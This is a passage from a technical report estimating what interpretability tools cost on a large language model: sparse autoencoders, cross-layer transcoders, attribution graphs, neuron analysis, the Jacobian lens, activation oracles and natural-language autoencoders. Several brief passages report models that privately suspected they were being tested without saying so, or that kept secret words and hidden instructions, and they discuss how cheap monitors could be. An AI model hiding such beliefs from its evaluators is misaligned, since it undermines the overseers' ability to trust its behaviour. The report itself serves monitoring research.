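or 22% of training compute. The table compares it with the other ways of covering all 61 layers, including the model's forward passes.

| What the analyst trains | Latents in total | FLOP | Share of the model's training | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
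|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, 262,000 latents per layer | 16 million | 1.2e22 | 0.4% | $19,000 |
| SAEs, 16 million latents per layer | 980 million | 3.4e24 | 110% | $5.6 million |
| The same, ideal sparse kernels | 980 million | 5.6e23 | 19% | $940,000 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 30 million | 4.2e22 | 1.4% | $70,000 |
| CLT | 30 million | 6.5e23 | 22% | $1.1 million |
| The same, ideal sparse kernels | 30 million | 7.9e21 | 0.3% | $13,000 |

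The rows with ideal kernels are lower bounds because they count only the forward passes of the encoder and the model.

### Whether the extra decoders are worth it

On the reference model, a CLT latent takes about 16 times as much compute as a per-layer transcoder latent. Ameisen and colleagues argue that CLTs are worth the extra compute per latent because they need far fewer latents. The team found that CLTs trained with the same total compute, even without sparse kernels, did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about equally well on others.

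Their main measure is the replacement score, the share of influence on the model's output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt through latents alone, without passing through parts the transcoders failed to reconstruct. In one of their examples, with 10 million latents of each kind, the CLT scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders 0.37. In another, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

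Other groups have partly confirmed this. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with colleagues from five organisations, report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025) that CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters on GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. But they describe the per-layer results as "not dramatically worse".

These models are shallow, and the examples above come from an 18-layer research model, where a CLT latent takes only about five times as much compute as a per-layer one. At 61 layers, a CLT can have only a sixteenth as many latents as the per-layer approach for the same compute. It may well still work better, since deeper models presumably have longer chains to collapse, but nobody seems to have tested this at the reference model's depth.

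Because it collapses chains, a CLT can match each layer's output through different steps from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another over several layers, which the CLT's graph did not show. If the model also reinforces them this way, the CLT's graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism.

To reduce compute, Lindsey and colleagues tested an "incremental" CLT, in which latents that write to the same layer share decoder weights. It needs no more compute than per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. When they added a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output, it did about as well as an ordinary CLT with the same number of parameters.

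It is less clear whether that linear connection helps ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues found that it improved both reconstruction and the resulting graphs, while Lindsey and colleagues found that it improved reconstruction but usually lowered the replacement score. The two groups used different models and measures, so an analyst would have to test it on the model in question.

### What kernels save in practice

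Sparse kernels help CLTs more than SAEs because a CLT has many more decoder weights, and nearly all of them are unused on any one token. McDougall and colleagues used these kernels for Gemma Scope 2, which made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also initialized their CLTs from trained single-layer dictionaries, leaving out latents that duplicated a concept from an earlier layer. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

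Kernels don't reduce the CLT's parameter count. The 30-million-latent CLT on the reference model would have 6.8 trillion parameters, over six times as many as the model. Training it at 16 bytes per parameter would fill the memory of about 1,350 H100s, and at the reduced precision that works for SAEs it would still fill about 500.

Sparse decoding also speeds up training by less than it cuts FLOPs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, using 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion tokens. By the paper's formulas, sparse decoding reduces the arithmetic in a training step by a factor of about 56. On 128 GPUs, it made each step 2.9 times faster, from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. Chips still have to fetch weights and exchange data, and that work doesn't shrink in proportion to the arithmetic.

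If each of those steps covers one batch of 8,192 tokens, the full run takes about 39 hours, or 4,900 GPU-hours. The ByteDance team writes that it couldn't train larger CLTs because of the compute needed. With a speedup of 2.9 instead of the ideal speedup, the CLT on the reference model would take the equivalent of 7.5% of training compute, or about $370,000.

*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library for training CLTs and reports a smaller run on Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers and 307 million tokens. The run took 17.6 hours on eight H100s and cost about $420. The formula predicts 20 H100-hours at half of peak speed, but the run took 141, seven times as many. At that efficiency, the $1.1 million CLT in the table would cost nearly $8 million.

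Tuning adds to these figures, as it does for SAEs. Anthropic's CLTs use JumpReLU, which controls the number of active latents indirectly through a penalty, so reaching a target number can take several full training runs. Zhuo and colleagues set this number directly by keeping the 360 highest-scoring latents across all layers for each token. Their method left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained and 3% of latents dead, while JumpReLU left 32.2% unexplained and 41% dead, even with more active latents (452).

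Allocating those 360 places across all layers together gave middle layers up to 14 active latents each and the last layer fewer than one. The last layers need few active latents of their own because latents from earlier layers already write to them.

Data handling is harder for a CLT than for an SAE because training needs the input and output of every MLP at once. Storing these for 16 billion tokens would take 28 PB on the reference model. Zhuo and colleagues avoided this by running the model during training and keeping a mixed buffer of about 164,000 tokens.

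It is unclear how thoroughly the data needs to be shuffled. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs did significantly worse without shuffling, while Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable but made little difference to the final result. If the second finding holds for large models, a small buffer is enough and the 28 PB of storage is unnecessary.

### From transcoders to an attribution graph

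Once the transcoders are trained, an analyst can use them to draw an attribution graph, a map of how one prompt led to one output. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the latents active at each token, the possible outputs, and whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct (error nodes). Its edges show how strongly each node affected each later one.

Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". In the graph, the latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate latents for outputting that word's initial, and these together produce the acronym.

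To compute the edges, the analyst runs the model once and holds its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, all remaining interactions between latents are linear. The edge from latent s to a later latent t is

a_s × Σ w_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t, summed over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

where a_s is the activation of s, w_s,ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction that t reads, and J_ℓ carries e_t back to layer ℓ through the residual stream and the fixed attention patterns. One backward pass from t gives J_ℓ e_t for every layer and token, and therefore all edges into t. Unlike the gradient estimates in attribution patching, these edges are exact, though only for the replacement model with attention held fixed.

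A full graph takes one backward pass for every active latent. Longer prompts have more active latents and also make each pass longer, so the total grows with the square of the prompt's length. The Haiku CLT had an average of 235 active latents per token. With the same number on the reference model, a prompt of t tokens takes about

235t × 6.4e10 × t = 1.5e13 × t² FLOP

| Prompt length in tokens | Active latents | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost |
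|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23,500 | 1.5e17 | 0.08 | $0.25 |
| 1,000 | 235,000 | 1.5e19 | 8 | $25 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 million | 1.5e21 | 840 | $2,500 |
| 50,000 | 12 million | 3.8e22 | 21,000 | $63,000 |

These figures are probably several times too high, because the gradient bypasses the MLPs and doesn't have to cover tokens after the target. Still, a single full graph of a long agent transcript could take about 1% of the reference model's training compute. The graph also gets too big to store. At 2 bytes per possible edge, it takes about 1 GB for 100 tokens, 110 GB for 1,000 and 276 TB for 50,000.

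### Computing only part of the graph

Most of a full graph is of no use to the analyst. Pruning removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. If A holds the absolute edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

adds up the influence between every pair of nodes over paths of any length. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1/500 of the edges. In another acronym example, it left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236.

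Computing the whole graph first is wasteful because pruning discards so much of it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph adaptively. They start from the output, find the latents that affect it most, compute the edges into those latents, and repeat until they have explored enough nodes. They count the unexplored latents as errors.

With a fixed number of nodes to explore, the total cost grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. On the reference model, exploring 5,000 nodes costs about $5 for a 10,000-token prompt and $27 for a 50,000-token one. Nobody has established whether 5,000 nodes are enough for a transcript that long. Lindsey and colleagues list attribution graphs for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens as an open problem, partly because the important computation might be spread over many tokens.

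The most accessible tool for making these graphs is *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library from members of Anthropic's fellowship programme (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk and loads them only when needed, so making a graph takes little more GPU memory than the model itself. Users can limit the number of nodes to explore. They can also use the library through Neuronpedia, a website where people had made over 7,000 graphs by mid-2025, according to Lindsey and colleagues.

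The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters and is designed to run the whole model on one GPU. The reference model needs 32 GPUs, so an outside group would have to write much of the software to compute gradients across them, as it would for attribution patching.

Wider transcoders also take more compute. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by the DeepMind team, suggests that people doing circuit analysis may want transcoders with 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000, because the compute can become very large on bigger models. However, the wider transcoders give a richer analysis.

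Even evaluation sets are small. Ameisen and colleagues used 260 prompts to compare their graphs, citing the expense, and Zhuo and colleagues used 100.

Some gaps in the graphs don't come from limited compute. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that was active just after the correct option, but didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Patching attention heads could help explain that step.

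Error nodes can also prevent researchers from tracing a behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. A larger CLT might leave less error on such text, but the error would shrink slowly as the CLT grew. Zhuo and colleagues found that the unexplained variance scales as the number of latents to the power of −0.16, so halving it takes about 76 times as many latents.

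### How far any suite is from full coverage

Covering each layer of the reference model with 262,000 latents would take 0.4% of the model's training compute, but would capture only the more common concepts. This is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that finding every feature would take more compute than training the model.

Suppose full coverage means a dictionary with a billion latents on every layer, as Anthropic's rule of thumb suggests for concepts that appear once in a billion tokens. Each dictionary takes 5.1e25 FLOP to train, so all 61 take 3.1e27 FLOP. That is about 1,000 times the model's training compute, or 170 times with ideal kernels. The dictionaries would have 875 trillion parameters and fill the memory of about 66,000 H100s, even at reduced precision.

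This estimate counts many concepts more than once, since they often appear in several layers. If a typical concept spanned ten layers and a shared dictionary represented it once, the total would still be about 17 times the training compute. Anthropic's expectation therefore seems right for rare concepts, by a wide margin. The full estimate of 170 times the training compute is less forbidding in dollars. It comes to around $860 million for the reference model, or about eight days of Anthropic's spending on compute.

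Whether coverage gets relatively cheaper or more expensive as models grow depends mostly on how wide the dictionaries need to be. A dense transformer has roughly 12Ld² parameters, which also comes within about 20% of the reference model's active parameters. Training it on D tokens takes 72Ld²D FLOP. Dividing the compute for the dictionaries by this gives

share for an SAE on every layer ≈ nT / (6dD)

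share for a CLT ≈ nLT / (24dD)

where n is now the number of latents per layer. If n grows in step with the model's width and T in step with its training data, the share stays constant for SAEs but rises with depth for CLTs. If the dictionary stays the same size while the model grows, the share falls. For example, Anthropic's estimate for a CLT with 5 million latents comes to 1.6% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, and the same CLT would take 0.7% of the reference model's.

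But a dictionary of fixed size probably explains less of a larger model. Anthropic's CLT with 10 million latents had a reconstruction error of 11.5% on the 18-layer model, with 88 latents active per token. Its CLT with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7% on Haiku, with 235 active per token. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in more than size, but it fits OpenAI's finding that larger models need wider SAEs to reach the same error.

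Depth may matter more than width for the next few models. Kimi K3 is deeper than K2 but no wider. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million latents would take 9.8e23 FLOP on K3, 50% more than on K2, and would have fewer latents per layer.

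## Working without a trained dictionary

Training dictionaries makes wide coverage expensive. Several methods skip that step and use what the model already has, such as its neurons or its ability to answer questions in plain language. On the reference model, most of these methods cost between nothing and a few thousand dollars to set up, compared with about $19,000 for SAEs with 262,000 latents on every layer.

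### Why researchers set neurons aside

On each token, a neuron takes a positive or negative value and adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to that value. Researchers invented SAEs mainly because neurons often don't stand for single concepts. One neuron in an image model fired for both cats' faces and car fronts, and the problem seemed worse in language models. In 2023, Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on how well a rater could explain them, and the median score was 0 out of 14. In an automated study the same year, OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

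Both figures come from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI study and now works at Goodfire, argues that the field misread the evidence. Most researchers blamed superposition for tangled neurons. Under superposition, each neuron would take part in many unrelated concepts, and separating them would require a dictionary. Cammarata thinks that older architectures and weak tools made neurons look more tangled than they are, and that many apparently unrelated meanings grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

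If he is right, analysts don't need to train a dictionary. A forward pass already computes the neurons, so analysts only have to record them. The reference model uses nine experts of 2,048 neurons in each of 60 layers, or about 1.1 million neurons per token.

Finding out what makes each neuron fire still requires running the model on a lot of text. Goodfire's researchers used a corpus of 10 billion tokens for one of their tests. Running the reference model on that much text would take 6.4e20 FLOP, or about $1,100. Since the router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, an average routed neuron would run on only about 200 million of those tokens. Saving every activation would take 22 PB, but a list of the 100 strongest examples for each of the 47 million routed neurons would fit in about 40 GB. Describing the neurons from those examples is a separate expense.

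### The evidence for neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. On each forward pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the ones researchers find easiest to describe.

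The Goodfire team then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron it studied. Given only the description, another model acting as a judge could tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. That comparison is fairly easy compared with predicting the neuron's value token by token. When the researchers replaced a strongly firing neuron's values with ones predicted from its description, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

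How many neurons have a single meaning depends on the definition. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive values and one for negative.) He acknowledges that his numbers depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use several criteria for a single meaning, and that a neuron can pass one and fail another. *Do we need sparsity afterall*, a set of exploratory experiments on Gemma-2-2B, found that most of the model's neurons were dense and polysemantic, meaning they fire often and on unrelated things.

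Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron promotes the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is the same in both cases, though it would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but mostly over neurons related to the fact.

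Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares untrained neurons with the usual tools. Neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. A probe on the reference model costs about $1 in compute and possibly $50,000 in expert labels, so a detector that needs no labels could be worth having even if somewhat less accurate.

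### Groups of neurons

A single neuron often does little by itself. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on 10 million prompts and used one gradient per prompt to score how much each neuron affected the predicted next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, counted which ones appeared together more often than expected by chance, and grouped them with a clustering algorithm.

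One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changes the prediction drastically. Removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers leaves it almost unchanged, as long as four neurons that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts are also kept. Removing any one of the six has almost no effect, because the others make up for it. Exact patching of one neuron at a time would therefore have missed the whole group, and would have taken 1,700 H100-hours per prompt on the reference model.

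The search itself takes little compute. If the prompts average 200 tokens (an assumption), the forward and backward passes on the reference model take

10 million × 200 × 4 × 3.2e10 = 2.6e20 FLOP

or about $430. The tests that follow change only the last token, so the analyst can save the results for earlier tokens and recompute just one token per test. A group that spans 12 layers has 78 possible runs of neighbouring layers to test. With three tests each, that makes 234 one-token passes, no more than reading one short prompt.

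The main weakness of this approach is its low coverage. On new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of cases, and of at least twelve layers in only 3.3%. The remaining cases may involve too many neurons for this approach, or the search may have missed the right groups. Shilov and colleagues also left out the last two of the model's 32 layers because important neurons were less sparse there.

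### How many neurons larger models need

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured the share of its neurons a model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four dense families, this share falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rises. The last column is the ratio of the nominal model sizes.

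| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise in neurons | Rise in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 100× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 23× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 4× |

In every model family in this table, the number of neurons needed rises more slowly than the number of parameters. As models grow, an analysis that handles each important neuron once therefore takes less compute relative to running the model. Its total compute still rises, and so does the amount of material someone has to read.

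inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they had left the shared expert alone and out of the count. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all of them together lowers this to 12%.

At 12%, the reference model would need about 130,000 neurons per token, compared with 235 active latents in Anthropic's CLT on Haiku. A full attribution graph for a 1,000-token prompt would therefore cost about $14,000 with neurons, compared with $25 with the CLT. This comparison is too favourable to the CLT, which failed to reconstruct a fifth of what it was trained to imitate. Most questions also don't need the full graph. Attribution patching scores every neuron for one behaviour in about half a second, and the analyst can then follow only the highest-scoring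 ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, earlier work on subject–verb agreement found neuron circuits that were as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE latents.

Using neurons saves the compute needed to train a dictionary, but makes a complete account of a prompt much longer. The largest model in either sparsity study has 35 billion parameters, and the reference model's 12% is an extrapolation. Cammarata reports that neurons look similarly clean in models as large as Kimi K3, but this is evidence about how easy each neuron is to read, not how many the account must include.

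It is also unclear how much of this selectivity comes from the neurons themselves. In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This test hasn't been run on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. The choice of text is another concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) wants to see results on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, because safety researchers care most about unusual situations.

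### The Jacobian lens

Researchers still need a way to interpret a neuron's output. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It translates any direction in the residual stream into words the model is likely to say.

The last step of a language model multiplies the final residual stream by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The older logit lens applies W_U to earlier layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last one. That works in later layers, but in earlier ones it mostly produces fragments. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the change in coordinates. They measure how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ changes the final stream, then average over many prompts and positions:

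J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Each J_ℓ is a single d × d matrix, the Jacobian averaged over prompts. Averaging matters because a gradient from one prompt mixes what the activation means in general with how the model uses it in that prompt. On a two-step reasoning question whose answer is "red", the lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. On alignment tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional" when the model had not written that it suspected a test. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't require anyone to choose the concept in advance, but the vocabulary must have a single token for it.

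Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each of the d numbers in the final stream. Each pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer at once. Anthropic used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. On the reference model, a backward pass without weight gradients takes about 2N per token, so the total is

7,168 × 1,000 × 128 × 6.4e10 = 5.9e19 FLOP

Computing the reference model's lens takes 33 H100-hours, which costs about $100 and is 0.002% of the training compute. The lens's 61 matrices take up 6 GB in total. *Anthropic's J-Lens, a research engineer's analysis* reports 8.2e16 FLOP for the same recipe on GPT-2 Medium, close to what the formula gives. The chip in that run reached only 12% of its peak speed. At that efficiency, the reference model's lens would cost about $400.

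The compute required grows with N × d, so as models get wider it rises faster than the compute needed to run them. Moving to Kimi K3, which has the same width, multiplies it by 3.3. Much of this can be saved by using fewer prompts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens beat the alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as 10 prompts, and more prompts helped only modestly. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* judges that amount of work feasible even on frontier models. Using 10 prompts on the reference model would cost about $1.

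An analyst who cares about only a few words can save even more compute. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which traces the influence of input tokens, computes one product of a vector with the matrix, which takes one backward pass, instead of building the full matrix. The same method works here, so watching for 100 words takes 100 backward passes per prompt instead of 7,168.

For each token at each layer, the lens takes 2d² FLOP to apply its matrix and 2dV to score the vocabulary, where V is the vocabulary size. Scoring the vocabulary takes most of the compute. But everything before the softmax is nearly linear, so the analyst can compute the direction for each watched word in advance. Each word then takes only 2d FLOP, like a linear probe. The table assumes V = 160,000 and a trillion tokens of traffic a day.

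| What the lens scores on each token | FLOP | Share of a forward pass | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at one layer | 14,336 | 0.00002% | $0.02 |
| 1,000 words at five layers | 7.2e7 | 0.1% | $120 |
| Full vocabulary at one layer | 2.4e9 | 3.7% | $4,000 |
| Full vocabulary at all layers | 1.5e11 | 230% | $240,000 |

Applying a softmax to a short watch list can cause false alarms, because it forces the scores to add up to 1. If all the watched words concern violence, at least one will get a substantial score even when someone asks about the weather. A monitor should use the raw scores instead.

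The lens may not work on every model. *J-Lens, a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it scored below the logit lens at all 11 layers. In the engineering analysis, the lens was also worse at predicting GPT-2 Medium's next token until a simple correction was added to the matrix. Next-token prediction is a questionable test, since the lens does badly on it in Sonnet 4.5 too. It does better there at revealing intermediate steps, which is what researchers want it for. But even in Sonnet 4.5, the readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

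Some of the noise comes from positions with erratic gradients. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens also changes how gradients flow back through the model and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

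The result is still one matrix per layer, so apart from the filtering, using it takes no more compute than before. Fitting shouldn't take many more backward passes either, because each pass already produces separate gradients for every position. The analyst has to keep a running sum for each cluster, which takes up 6 GB or more, and may need extra prompts to fill the small clusters.

### Models that put activations into words

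An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start from a copy of the model under study and train only a small set of extra weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text that produced the activations was positive. After an early layer, the researchers add one recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. The training examples cover questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification, and guessing the text just before or after the activation.

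Their dataset had about a million examples and 65 million tokens. Training took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 H200-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. The main weights stay fixed, so training takes about 4N per token, and the arithmetic alone accounts for only about an eighth of those hours. On the reference model the arithmetic comes to

6.5e7 × 4 × 3.2e10 = 8.3e18 FLOP

or under 5 H100-hours. With the same overhead as the published runs, that becomes about 40 H100-hours, or $120. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a recipe that uses only 22.6 million tokens for an oracle that reads every layer of Qwen3.6-27B.

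If the oracle for the reference model reads 1,000 activations and a 100-token prompt, then writes 100 tokens, each question takes about 0.4 seconds on one H100, including the run that produces the activations. At that rate, 3,000 questions cost roughly $1. But asking one question per 1,000 tokens of live traffic would more than double the compute needed to serve the model, so a developer would have to use oracles only on samples of traffic or on conversations that a probe has already flagged.

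The oracles' answers are often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that had learned to keep a secret. When the models hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. When the models followed hidden instructions that they would not reveal, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, talking to the model worked at least as well as using the oracle.

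Many of an oracle's statements are too vague to check, so it is hard to say how many are false. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a test of published Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to verify. How confident the oracle sounds doesn't help much in telling which statements are false. Another group reduced invented answers by asking each question several times and keeping only the answers that agreed often enough. Taking ten samples per question makes each answer cost up to ten times as much, which is still well under a cent.

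*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that describes activations in text without needing questions. Two copies of the model are trained together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method resembles an SAE with sentences in place of latents. Anthropic used it when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

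Training one takes more compute than training an oracle because the first copy has to generate new text throughout training. Suppose training on the reference model uses a million activations, with eight 100-token descriptions of each. The first copy then generates 800 million tokens (2N per token), and both copies train on them (6N per token for each copy). If the chips generate text at a tenth of their normal speed, this takes about 460 H100-hours, or $1,400. The number of activations is a guess, and the cost grows in proportion to it. Updating all the weights of both copies at 16 bytes per parameter would fill the memory of more than 400 H100s.

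This training does not directly reward true statements. It barely penalizes the first copy for a false detail if the second can still rebuild the activation, so plausible but false details may survive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three Claude models, but they still confirmed their audit findings with other methods. An analyst should plan for the same checks.

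### Splitting the weights or training sparse ones

Weight decomposition shifts the expense from handling activations to training parameters. It splits each of the model's matrices into a sum of simple pieces, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. One expert matrix in the reference model has 7,168 × 2,048 weights. Writing it as 2,048 pieces, each the product of one column and one row, takes 2,048 × (7,168 + 2,048) numbers, or 29% more than the matrix itself. The analyst therefore has to train something larger than the model, and at 16 bytes per parameter it would fill the memory of about 270 H100s. The compute might be modest, at around $400 per billion tokens for one forward and backward pass on each. But researchers introduced the approach on toy models in 2025, and we can only guess how many tokens or passes a trillion-parameter model would need.

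OpenAI tried changing the model itself. In November 2025, its researchers published small transformers trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. *Do we need sparsity afterall* notes that this gives smaller and less tangled circuits. However, OpenAI's researchers estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times the compute of ordinary models with the same ability. Retraining the reference model that way would cost between $500 million and $5 billion, and running it would take a similar multiple of the usual compute. For now, the approach makes sense only for small models that researchers build to study.

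## Restricting the analysis to some layers, directions or data

Training a dictionary takes less compute if it covers only part of what the model does. For G dictionaries of n latents each, activations of width d and T tokens, the total is roughly

T × (2N + 12 × G × n × d)

The 2N term is the compute for running the model, and the rest is for training the dictionaries. Analyzing fewer layers reduces G, and projecting the activations onto fewer directions reduces d, but neither saves much of the compute for running the model. Using fewer tokens reduces the compute for both running the model and training the dictionaries.

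### Fewer layers

Each layer of a transformer adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity in *Group-SAE* to train one SAE for several layers. They measured the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers on 10 million tokens, then merged the most similar layers into groups. They trained each group's SAE on a billion tokens, taking each token's activation from a random layer in the group.

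| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% |

On Pythia-1B, training one SAE per group of layers instead of one per layer cut the number of SAEs by 62.5% but compute by only 53.7%, because the model still had to process the same tokens. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Smaller SAEs trained on every layer with the same total compute did worse, raising the model's loss by 8.1% when their reconstructions replaced the activations, compared with 6.4% for the grouped SAEs.

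If the reference model's 61 layers fell into 23 groups, the same proportion as in Pythia-1B, SAEs with 262,000 latents would cost about $7,800 instead of $19,000. This figure is a guess because Ghilardi and colleagues tested only small models from one family. Grouping also reduces the number of latents to interpret, but not the compute needed to run the trained SAEs, because the analyst still has to encode every layer's activations.

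At Google DeepMind, McDougall and colleagues instead trained crosscoders on only four layers of each Gemma 3 model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth. Crosscoders are SAEs that reconstruct several layers jointly. Each latent reads from one of the four layers and writes to that layer and the later ones. If the latents are spread evenly across layers, each has 2.5 decoder directions on average, compared with 31 for a crosscoder on all 61 layers of the reference model. With the encoder included, the four-layer version uses a ninth of the compute per latent. With a million latents and 8 billion tokens, it would cost about $2,900, compared with $19,000 for the full version.

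The team started from trained single-layer dictionaries, as it did with its cross-layer transcoders. At the end of training, the decoder directions were still fairly close to their starting values, which suggests that the single-layer latents were already good approximations.

The four layers in the 27-billion-parameter model are 16, 31, 40 and 53. If the model computes something at layer 20 and stops using it by layer 30, the crosscoder can't show it.

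### Fewer directions

The savings from a projection depend on which activations the analyst studies. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found the directions along which activations vary most and tested how many of them a model needs. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the top 39.1% of directions in the attention output were enough to undo 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting that output to zero. The same recovery took 95.3% of directions for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. A projection could therefore cut d by a factor of about 2.6 for attention outputs, but by only about 3% for the residual stream.

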